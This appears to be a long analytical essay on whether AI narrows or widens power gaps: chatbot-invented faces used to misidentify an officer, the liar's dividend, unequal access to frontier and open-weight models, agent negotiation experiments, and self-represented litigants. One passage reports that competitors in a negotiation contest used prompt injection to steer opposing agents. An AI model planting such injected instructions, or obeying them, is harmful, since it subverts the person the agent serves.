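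AI can also produce a convincing picture of the wrong person. After Good's death, people asked chatbots to remove the officer's mask from images of the shooting. The software can't recover features that the camera never recorded, so it invents plausible ones. Social media users attached the name Steve Grove to one of these faces, and NPR found that people had wrongly accused two real men with that name, a gun shop owner in Missouri and the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. Journalists identified the officer, Ross, using court records of an earlier incident that officials had mentioned.

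The mistake shows why better access to AI does not necessarily produce better evidence. A court would test an identification before punishing anyone, but strangers online can threaten a man within minutes. Real officers and their families can face threats too, which is the government's main argument for masks.

Officials and technology companies have responded mostly by restricting people who identify officers. In 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn proposed making it a crime to publish a federal officer's name with intent to obstruct an investigation or immigration operation. Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, after the attorney general demanded it. In January 2026 Meta began blocking links to ICE List. California instead banned most officers from wearing masks, but a federal judge blocked the ban for federal agents.

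Immigration officers also have an identification tool, a phone app called Mobile Fortify that compares a person's face with images in government databases. People cannot refuse the scan, according to a Homeland Security document that 404 Media published. As in Schneier's example of a police stop, the two sides are unequal because only the officers can search government records. The activists rely on public photographs, and a company can cut them off from most of their audience by blocking a link.

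### The liar's dividend

Once people know that AI can fabricate a video, someone caught on a real one can call it fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend". A lawyer for Guy Reffitt, who took part in the attack on the US Capitol in 2021, suggested that the video evidence might include deepfakes, but the jury convicted Reffitt. In September 2025 President Trump said a video of someone throwing objects from a White House window was probably AI-generated, although his staff had already treated it as real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI.

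In *The Liar's Dividend*, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing a scandal as misinformation. Across experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, they did when people had read about the scandal, but not when people had watched it on video. That is encouraging for people who film officials, but the experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, before convincing AI video was cheap and common.

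AI edits can make genuine footage easier to dismiss, even when the editor wants to help the victim. Days after Pretti's death, Senator Dick Durbin showed the Senate a picture of the scene. Someone had used AI to sharpen a frame from a real video, and the edited image showed an officer without a head. Durbin's office said it had not known the picture was altered. The original video was genuine, but the government's defenders could now point to a doctored image.

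Officials use altered images as well. That same month the White House posted an altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a Minnesota activist, that showed her crying during her arrest. The original, which Noem's account had posted earlier, showed Levy Armstrong looking calm. Critics could expose the alteration only because the government had already released the original.

In the Minneapolis shootings, officials have mainly disputed what the videos mean and have not needed to call them fake. That claim would be hard to make in Pretti's case, because several people filmed from different positions and their videos support one another. A recording like Crespo's, made by one person in a closed room, is easier to deny, especially if everyone else there works for the police.

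## How equal is access to powerful AI?

Access to AI in late 2026 is much less equal than access to cameras, where a bystander's phone can film an arrest about as well as a police officer's camera can. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) separates three dimensions of inequality in AI agents. Availability is whether someone can get and use an agent at all, quality is how capable and reliable the agent is, and quantity is how many agents the person can run.

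### Why agents differ from a better tool

A better tool makes its owner more productive, but the owner still has to do the work. Agents can take over whole tasks and work in parallel, so Sharp and colleagues compare running many of them to directing a workforce. Agents can also negotiate, bid and plan against other people's agents. The outcome may then depend on whose agents are better rather than on how the people deal with each other.

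In several studies of companies, AI raised the productivity of less experienced staff, which narrowed the gap between them and more experienced staff. Sharp and colleagues are cautious about these encouraging findings because the workers used AI to help with their own work. The gap may not narrow when agents run an entire process with little human input.

A landlord company could always hire more staff, but an AI agent may give a tenant who could never afford help a first chance to delegate any of the work. That favours the tenant. But the landlord also no longer has to recruit, train and manage a person for each extra block of work, so how much it can take on depends increasingly on its computing budget.

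### Availability: models that most people cannot use

AI companies have stronger models than they release, and they offer some models only to selected customers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of its Mythos model to about 150 organisations. In June it released Fable 5 to the public but kept Mythos restricted because of cybersecurity concerns, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026).

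Customers can also lose access to a model they already use. The same month, Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide after a US export control order, according to *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally* (iTnews). Parekh (2026) writes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the government kept Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's too.

Even official testers don't always get early access to powerful AI. In September, Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute before release. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had not had early access to an Anthropic model.

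Anthropic's chief executive described further limits in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model does not affect the models customers already use.

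Amodei also promises, as an experiment, that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers two weeks hopelessly short for slowing a process in which AI helps to build better AI.

The 14-day wait does even less to equalize access, which is not its purpose. Outsiders would get a new model as soon as Anthropic's researchers only if the company released it to everyone within those 14 days. While the pause on releases lasts, the researchers could start using a new model on the fifteenth day, but the public could not use it at all.

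Such limits have a good reason, since a model that finds security flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Anthropic has also given some outsiders access. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models. But they are there to test the models, not to use them on anyone's behalf, and groups such as tenants' unions are unlikely to get early access.

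Public release of a model doesn't guarantee that people can use it. Sharp and colleagues identify cost, language and digital skills as barriers, and they distinguish access to a model from access to a working agent. An agent also needs software to direct the model and permission to enter other systems. If a landlord's payment portal and a court's filing system both block a tenant's agent, the agent can still advise the tenant but can't pay the rent or file court documents.

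### Quality: how far behind are open and cheap models?

The best model that anyone can download is about three months behind the best that the public can buy. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, had since reached 368. Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

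The size of the gap depends on the day it is measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its developer published the weights on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case these figures understate how far behind the public is.

Some trends had pointed to a smaller gap by now. In June, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on a related index and projected that the gap would vanish around 3 December, the day of Raschka's measurement. Dborin did not trust the forecast, because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

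The research organisation Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity in October (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). This weakens Zuckerberg's example of people using AI to repair their own systems, because defenders who rely on a downloaded model may be unable to find flaws that attackers with a newer model found months ago.

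A lag measured in months also hides large differences between tasks. Amazon (2026) published these scores for two of Anthropic's closed models and two open-weight models. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (GDPval-AA) | 84.4 | 90.8 | 89.0 | 86.2 |
| Public coding test (DeepSWE) | 75.2 | 71.3 | 77.9 | 74.2 |
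| Amazon's own coding tasks | 78.7 | 85.3 | 58.6 | 65.4 |
| Science tasks (Terminal-Bench Science) | 70.2 | 61.2 | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| Amazon's very long tasks | 72.6 | 60.1 | 13.1 | 20.5 |

The open-weight models match the closed ones on professional work and on the public coding test. On very long tasks, Fable 5.2 succeeds three and a half times as often as Ergo. Amazon designed two of these tests and has an interest in making Ergo look good, so the wide margins in its competitors' favour are more believable.

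One likely reason for the gap on long tasks is that small errors add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot correct its mistakes, will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time, compared with 90% for an agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time. A tenant who needs one good letter may therefore do as well with a cheap model as the landlord does with the best one, but may do worse if the agent has to reconstruct five years of service charges and manage the whole case.

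A lower price partly makes up for lower quality. On Amazon's coding tasks, Ergo costs about a tenth as much as Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Someone could run Ergo on a task about ten times for the price of running Opus once.

### Quantity: buying more work from the same model

People with more money can get more capability from the same model by paying for more attempts. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of solving a hard problem and its owner can recognise a correct answer. Twenty independent attempts give a 64% chance that at least one succeeds, and a hundred give more than 99%. Paying for a single agent to work longer has a similar effect, because the agent can check its reasoning, abandon a bad approach and try another.

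Extra agents add less when they are alike. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which similar agents increasingly duplicated one another's output, while teams with different models, tools or roles did better. If a model misreads a clause in a lease, a hundred copies of it will probably misread the clause too.

Few users could afford the search described in Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), in which the company's researchers set about 950 agents to search DNA databases for 21 hours. The agents found a system of enzymes whose function is still unknown (Bassi, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, 2026). Researchers in Copenhagen had unpublished work on essentially the same finding, and credit for it is disputed (Hunt, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026).

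The search took 19,950 agent-hours (950 × 21), equivalent to one agent running nonstop for more than two years. When Anthropic introduced weekly limits in 2025, it told most subscribers to its $20-a-month plan to expect 40 to 80 hours a week of Sonnet 4 in its coding tool. At that rate, a subscriber would need roughly five to ten years to get the same number of hours. The comparison is approximate because companies change their limits and an hour of searching DNA may need more or less computing power than an hour of coding.

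Users can avoid the wait by paying. Ergo cost an average of $1.41 for 14.3 minutes of work on Amazon's coding tasks. At that price, 19,950 hours would cost about $118,000. A large landlord could pay that alone. A tenant could not, but ten thousand tenants could cover it for about $12 each if somebody organised them.

However, few tenants would have any use for 950 agents, because a single lease, unlike a DNA database, does not divide easily into parts that agents can search at the same time. Extra agents are most useful to parties with large archives, such as a police department with years of video.

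### Do open models spread power?

Open-weight models make users less dependent on a supplier, because a developer cannot withdraw or degrade a copy already downloaded. Users without the hardware to run a model can rent it from any company that hosts it, and those companies compete on price. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day by August 2026. That was about twice what OpenAI's service for developers was processing at the end of March.

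Critics reply that publishing a model leaves most sources of AI companies' power in the same hands. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that openness alone would not spread power, because a few companies still controlled the data, computing power, development tools and routes to customers. Slater and Masiello (2023), in *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from ‘Big Tech’?*, cited Android as a precedent from older software. Android is open source, yet Google keeps significant control over its development, and the mobile market remains concentrated. They thought open alternatives could restrain dominant companies without replacing them.

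Amazon's Ergo supports part of the critics' case. The model has 1.1 trillion parameters and Amazon has optimised it for its own chips, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Anyone may download the weights, but at one byte per parameter the model would need about 1.1 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Its fastest mode produces 2,200 tokens a second, compared with a little over 400 in Amazon's standard service. Amazon decides who can use that mode, which it offers only as a limited preview on its own hardware (Millward, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, 2026).

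The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published a more hopeful analysis in August 2025, *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?* (Stanley, 2025). Stanley recalls that in 2022 and 2023 AI seemed likely to become expensive, secretive and centralised, like nuclear power. OpenAI reportedly spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4. By 2025 Stanley saw signs of a change. Making the basic models bigger seemed to bring ever smaller improvements, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained strong models at much lower cost. New methods might also let scattered computers do training that had needed a single large data centre.

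Stanley expected that many organisations would still be able to afford the later stages of development. Post-training, which refines a basic model for particular uses, cost tens of millions of dollars, not billions. His main worry was the cost of running models, because longer reasoning and more text in each request require more computing power. That favours large providers even if training becomes cheap.

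Since then, open-weight models have become much more useful. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 model for economically valuable work in early 2025, but that by August 2026 open-weight models could do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. People who could not afford a closed model have therefore gained a lot in absolute terms.

But the leading companies did not slow down. On Amazon's very long tasks, Anthropic's Opus models improved from 5.7% with version 4.8 to 60.1% with version 5.5, while no open-weight model in the comparison exceeded 20.5%. Stanley's point about basic models may still hold, because the improvement may have come from later stages of training. But the scores show that he could not count on stalled progress at the frontier to widen access. His worry about running costs also looks more justified now that companies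 can put hundreds of agents on one problem.

Slater and Masiello thought much would depend on whether smaller developers' models were good enough for most purposes, even if the largest companies' models were better. Open-weight models are now good enough for much professional work. But when their users compete against someone with a newer model, what counts as good enough can change with each release. Users can keep a model they have downloaded, but they need a new one to keep up, and the few companies that can afford to train one decide whether to publish its weights. Meta, for example, kept Muse Spark closed after people had built on its open models.

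## What happens when people or agents of unequal strength use AI against each other?

Since 2025, researchers have run several experiments in which AI agents bargain with each other, some for real people and some for imaginary clients. These are the closest existing studies to a direct test of symmetric access, because they measure what one side gains at the other's expense. In some experiments the two sides use different models, while in others everyone uses the same model and only the people instructing it differ.

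### When one side has the better model

*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a marketplace that Anthropic ran in December 2025 for 69 of its employees in San Francisco, in which AI agents did all the buying and selling. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack without consulting anyone.

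Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an equal chance of getting Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus runs was real, and its 186 deals were worth just over $4,000.

People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was.

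These estimates suggest that if only the seller moves from Haiku to Opus, the price rises by $2.68. If the buyer then does the same, the price falls by $2.45, ending 23 cents above where it started. The better model hardly changes the division when both sides have it, much as the contest model predicts for a tool that multiplies everyone's effort equally. But moving the better model from the buyer to the seller raises the price by $5.13, a quarter of the average price.

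The raw averages make the gap look larger because they cover different items. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a 30% difference that the blogger dgallitelli reads as exploitation of the weaker model. In Anthropic's like-for-like comparison, the buyer's model accounted for less than half of that difference.

The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice. After the bargaining, participants saw their results from all four runs without knowing how the runs differed. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus agents' deals 4.05 and Haiku agents' deals 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them preferred their Opus results, but the sample is too small to tell whether that is chance or a modest real preference. Unlike these participants, a real customer cannot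 compare results across runs, and someone who never learns what a better agent would have got has no grounds for complaining to an enforcer.

The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and at least one asked for a friendly agent to avoid seeming like "a haggler". The sums were small, and Anthropic sells the model that did better. Anthropic also notes that Opus agents may have found better opportunities, so the price differences could overstate their skill at haggling.

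*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had already found a similar pattern without human participants. Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba haggled over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other. Only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which another AI model had estimated.

The researchers used deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, as their baseline. Compared with that baseline, weaker models paid 1% to 2% more when buying from R1 and received 7% to 14% less when selling to it. Zhu and colleagues describe the second figure as lost earnings, but it measures the drop in sale price. Profit after wholesale costs would fall by a larger percentage. The average price in these deals was about $1.4 million, so expensive homes probably dominate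 both figures.

The seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. The average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points across seller models with GPT-3.5 as the buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buyer models with GPT-3.5 as the seller. If that held in real shops, a shop would gain more than its customers when both upgraded to the same better model. In Project Deal, however, the buyer's and seller's models mattered nearly equally. The results may differ because Zhu's sellers knew something important that the buyers didn't.

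Weaker models also made plain mistakes. Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B went over its user's budget in about 12% of cases, while DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's newer ones did so in 3% or fewer. Overspending was most common when the budget was low. Sharp and colleagues expect people with few alternatives to depend most on their agents, so the users who can least afford such a mistake may also be the most exposed to it. But agents with generous budgets settled sooner, and some told the seller what they could spend and then paid more than the list price.

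Zhu's models are now old, and a newer study complicates the result. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents for a supplier and a buyer, who had to agree on a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. When two OpenAI models negotiated with each other, the more capable one did better in either role. GPT-5-mini got 35% of the joint gain when it bought from GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 got 52% when it bought from GPT-5-mini.

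Across companies, a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it negotiated. Alibaba's best model, Qwen3-Max, kept 27% of the gain when it sold to the best models of OpenAI and Google. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 67% when it bought from the other two companies' models. Liang and Xu noticed that Gemini opened with aggressive demands, while Qwen, when selling, tended to add a margin to its costs and wait for a reply. A user who picks a model for its scores on coding or science tests may get a poor negotiator.

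More capable models did protect users from very bad deals. The least capable group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the best. Nearly all of these errors came from two older models that do not reason step by step before answering. A cheap current model would probably avoid most of them. Wide access to such models could therefore protect people from contracts that lose money, but it would not determine who gets the larger share of a profitable one.

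### The same model on both sides

Liang and Xu also had each model bargain against a copy of itself, so access was fully symmetric. The table shows the buyer's share of the joint gain.

| Company | Most capable model | Middle model | Least capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 38% | 42% | 40% |
| Google | 54% | 51% | 44% |
| Alibaba | 91% | 67% | 53% |

Neither side had a better tool in any of these negotiations, but the choice of tool had a large effect on the result. Buyers would want everyone to use Alibaba's best model, and sellers would want everyone to use OpenAI's. The companies need not have intended this, and the experiment cannot show which part of the models' training caused it. But even with identical terms of access for both sides, a landlord who offers tenants a free AI agent to negotiate their leases, and uses the same one, could first test several models and choose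 one that tends to favour landlords.

Two other experiments gave one agent more information than the other, with different results. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents that could see the other side's preferences understood them accurately but did not reliably benefit. When only the seller had this information, the buyer gained and the seller lost slightly. The sellers tended to concede without asking for anything in return. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), better-informed suppliers opened with higher prices, conceded less and took more of the gain. In one condition the two sides almost never reached agreement, though each condition had only a few runs.

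The kind of information may explain the difference. An accommodating agent that learns what its opponent wants may offer it, whereas an agent that knows its opponent is guessing about costs can safely start with a high price. Either way, the first result counts against Schneier's general claim that information is worth more to whoever already has an advantage, because the informed seller had the advantage and gave it up.

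### The same model, different instructions

Two people bargaining through AI agents will usually give them different instructions, even if both agents run on the same model. Imas, Lee and Misra studied this in *Agentic Interactions*, using negotiations over a used Toyota Camry. Each participant wrote instructions for one agent to sell the car and another to buy it. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, so every deal divided $4,000 between them. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked, and they earned more if their agents did better. A separate group of people bargained over the same car without AI.

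*Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports in its abstract that deals made by AI agents varied at least as much as deals between humans, even though the agents ran on identical software. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* gives the samples as 299 people with agents and 304 without, and reports that the variance was 16.5% higher with agents. eLLMo sells simulated customers and uses the study to promote them, so it has reason to stress that number. Because variance measures squared distances from the average, the typical distance in dollars was only about 8% greater. Even splits also fell from about 35% of deals to 14% with agents.

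*Agentic Interactions*, Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk Imas gave that January, reports that the identity of the person who wrote the instructions predicted 73% of the variation. Traits the researchers measured, such as personality and gender, explained about 17%. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and warn that it could become a new source of inequality.

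The 73% probably overstates how much lasting skill matters. Each person submitted one final set of instructions for each role, so someone who found a good phrase by luck would look as skilled as someone who could write good instructions every time. A second task with new instructions would help tell them apart. Bronevetsky also expects people's instructions to matter less as companies train agents specifically to negotiate.

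The gap between men's and women's results was also the reverse of the gap in human bargaining, so the agents did not simply reproduce existing advantages. Someone who negotiates badly face to face may write very good instructions for an agent. A landlord company can hire such a person and use the instructions in thousands of negotiations, but a tenants' union can also share one good set with all its members at almost no extra cost.

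*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger competition, in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for the same small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations, including some between a landlord and a tenant. Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached agreement more often, and so earned more overall in negotiations over several issues. In negotiations that ended in a deal, though, warm agents got less and dominant ones got more.

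MIT Sloan's press release, *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator*, stresses the first finding, but the second matters more for power. A landlord with ten other applicants loses little if one negotiation fails, so the landlord's agent can risk being dominant. A tenant who must find a home by the first of the month needs a deal, and a friendly agent may get one by accepting a higher rent. Participants chose their own style, so other traits of the people who wrote warm instructions might also explain part of the pattern.

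Some competitors instead used prompt injection, slipping text into the conversation that the opposing model treats as an instruction. This could be very effective. An ordinary user would have to know about the trick to guard against it, whereas a company's technical staff probably already know about it.

Project Deal seems to contradict both studies. Participants who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not sell more items or pay lower prices. Their higher sale prices came almost entirely from higher asking prices, which were about $26 above other people's. But aggression is only one feature of a set of instructions, and 69 people are too few to reveal a small effect. More importantly, the instructions in Project Deal came from an interview with Claude, which may have evened out differences in how well people could express themselves. Imas's participants had to write a whole strategy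 themselves. An agent that asks its user good questions could reduce the advantage of people who express themselves well.

The studies also differ on the value of a better model. Anthropic found a clear advantage, but according to Imas's slides, better models made "not much of a difference". Both findings can be true if Imas and colleagues gave both sides the better model, because Anthropic's estimates imply that the price barely changes when both sides upgrade.

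People may also pass up the most profitable way of using an agent. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people bargained in groups with the help of the same model. They preferred to use it as an adviser, although the groups earned most when they could let it negotiate for them. Such caution is understandable when an agent can exceed its budget, but it means that people with equal access may make very different use of the model's capabilities.

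### Waiting, walking away and refusing to bargain

These experiments equalise much of what makes one party stronger than another in real negotiations. In the Camry sale, neither side gained anything if talks failed. In a rent dispute, the tenant may lose a home if talks fail, while the landlord may lose a few weeks' income. The landlord can more easily walk away, so the tenant has the weaker position even with the better agent.

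Liang and Xu did vary one such advantage, the ability to wait, by setting how quickly a deal lost value for each side with each round of offers. In negotiations between the two OpenAI models, the buyer got about 67% of the gain when the buyer could wait and the seller could not, and about 26% when this was reversed. That 40-point swing is more than twice the 17-point swing from switching which side had the better model.

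The researchers chose a large difference in patience. A deal lost 10% of its value each round for the patient side and 60% for the impatient side, which is harsher pressure than most people face. The main factors in the experiment together explained only 15% of the variation in shares, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation. The finding still fits the deposit dispute, because a landlord company can wait six months for the right offer, while a tenant may need the money to rent the next flat.

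The agents exploited impatience less than they could have. In theory, an impatient buyer facing a patient seller should have got about 13% of the gain, but across all nine models, such buyers got 40%. This compares AI agents with an ideal strategist rather than with people, so it does not show that delegating to AI would help someone who needs money quickly. Agents trained to bargain harder might also exploit impatience more.

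An impatient party can also tell its agent to act as if it could wait. When delay was moderately costly, sellers using seven of the nine models did better on average by doing this. But both agents in the experiment knew the stated level of patience and took it as fact. A landlord's agent would have reason to doubt a tenant who claimed to be in no hurry, especially if it could see when the tenant's old lease ended.

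In the experiments, the other side also always talks to the agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents could shift power towards ordinary users by negotiating terms and challenging unfair charges. But it points out that websites can block agents or give them a worse service, often in secret, and that many sites' terms forbid automated access. A court issued a preliminary injunction in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity, and a standard is emerging under which an agent needs permission from both the user and the website. A company that can keep agents out can refuse to haggle with them. The customer's agent may then find a cheaper seller, if there is one, but its bargaining skill no longer helps.

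### Why weaker people gain in some studies and lose in others

Studies of people working on their own often reach more hopeful results than the bargaining experiments. In one of the best known, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers, some of whom had an AI assistant that suggested replies. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled gained the most, while the best gained little. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) found the same tendency across much of the research on individual tasks, although quality can fall when a task is beyond the model's ability or people rely on it too much.

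A trial in Kenya found the reverse. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 small-business owners and gave a randomly chosen group an adviser based on GPT-4. The adviser had no clear effect on average revenue and profit, but owners whose businesses had been doing well improved by just over 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. Stronger and weaker owners had asked similar questions and received similar answers, so the researchers traced the difference to what owners did with the advice. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, say that the weaker owners followed generic or misleading suggestions because they lacked the judgement to reject them.

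The two results conflict less than they seem, because the tasks differ. When a customer can't log in, the problem has a known solution, and the support worker soon finds out whether it worked. An assistant that supplies the solution gives beginners what the best workers already knew, just as basic legal competence helps a tenant more than it helps a landlord's lawyers. A shopkeeper who asks how to raise profits gets a list of reasonable ideas, such as cutting prices or advertising more. Any of them could be wrong for that shop, so the advice helps shopkeepers more if they can tell which ideas to ignore.

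School mathematics fits this explanation less well. Its exercises have known answers, yet Google DeepMind reported in 2026 that the stronger students gained most when classes in Sierra Leone used its AI tutor for eight weeks. Perhaps a student needs some grasp of the subject to learn from an explanation, whereas a support worker can send a good reply without fully understanding it. Students also have to use a tutor before it can help them, and in a Tennessee trial by Oreopoulos and Low the same year, they seldom used the AI tutor they had.

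Bargaining is more like the Kenyan task than the call centre's because the best offer depends on what the opponent will do, and the opponent may have the same adviser. Deciding whether to accept half the deposit today has no known standard to meet, unlike writing a letter about the law. Money also matters because it buys a better model and the time to wait.

The bargaining experiments measure relative position, since one side gains what the other loses when the price changes. The studies of individual work and learning measure productivity, income or test scores. In Kenya the gap in business performance widened, which could later give the more successful owners more power, but the trial did not set them against the less successful ones.

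The beginners and experienced workers in the call centre were not opponents either, since both negotiate pay with their employer. If a beginner with AI can do nearly as well as an experienced worker, the company can replace its experienced staff more cheaply, which weakens their position when they ask for a raise. AI would then make workers more equal to each other while widening the gap between them and the company. Rinehart found that gains on individual tasks do not automatically lead to higher wages, and that the workers AI is most likely to replace are not the ones who benefit most from using it.

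## Does AI help individuals in disputes with institutions?

The agents in the bargaining experiments could only reach a deal with each other or walk away. But someone in dispute with a bank, insurer or council can often turn to a third party, such as a court or regulator, that applies the same rules to both sides. Scholars studied who gains from equal rules long before both sides could also use the same AI.

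### Equal rules before AI

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter asked why courts that treat everyone alike so often favour the better-off. His explanation starts with how often each party goes to court. A "one-shotter", such as a tenant trying to recover a deposit, may go once in a lifetime. A "repeat player", such as a landlord company, has many similar cases and expects more.

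A repeat player, such as a large landlord, can write its contracts with later disputes in mind, keep specialist lawyers and get to know the court's staff. It can also pay the tenants who have strong claims and fight the others, so that judges rule mostly on cases it is likely to win, and those rulings shape later ones. A tenant who can get the whole deposit back today has no reason to hold out for a precedent that would help other tenants. AI can supply some of the repeat player's expertise, but a tenant with only one case still cannot spread the risk over many.

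Open-records laws show a similar pattern. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, and Congress had journalists particularly in mind. Kwoka (2016), in *FOIA, Inc*, examined requests to six agencies and found that commercial requesters dominated at some of them. Some companies did nothing but request federal records and resell them. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Returning FOIA to the Press*, journalists make fewer than 3% of federal requests. They complain of long delays and of having no practical remedy when an agency wrongly refuses. Reporters with deadlines often can't plan around a delay the way a company that files requests every week can.

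The Indian state of Karnataka, whose capital is Bangalore, put its land records online in a project called Bhoomi. Some 9,000 village accountants had previously kept them by hand. Chawla's official account, *Bhoomi*, describes 20 million computerised records covering 6.7 million farmers, and says that the openness lets citizens challenge arbitrary action. LSE's *Property and politics in globalising Bangalore* (2013) reports that several studies questioned whether poorer people gained. The open-data researcher Michael Gurstein wrote in 2010 that companies and better-off people had used surveyors and lawyers to look for gaps and mistakes in the records that would help them acquire poor people's land.

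We cannot infer from these case reports how often this happened. A farmer who no longer depends on the village accountant for a copy of a title may also have gained. But finding a flaw in a title was only useful to someone who could pay for the lawsuit, and AI makes such flaws much easier to find.

### Suing without a lawyer

The best data on AI in a channel open to everyone come from American federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that for two decades, about 11% of civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions, involved someone without a lawyer. That share rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. There were 41,490 such cases that year, up from an annual average of 23,210 before 2023. *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) reports that people without lawyers had filed another 29,323 in 2026 by May.

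Nearly all the growth came from people who were suing. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff roughly doubled, from 19,705 to 39,167 a year, while those with a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. In debt and eviction cases, which mostly go to state courts, the individual is usually the defendant. The federal figures therefore provide little evidence about whether AI helps people when an institution sues them.

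AI is a likely cause, because the share rose most in cases that mainly require a clear written account of events, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and barely changed in complex areas such as patents. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that household debt and missed payments were rising at the same time, and that self-representation also grew after the 2008 financial crisis.

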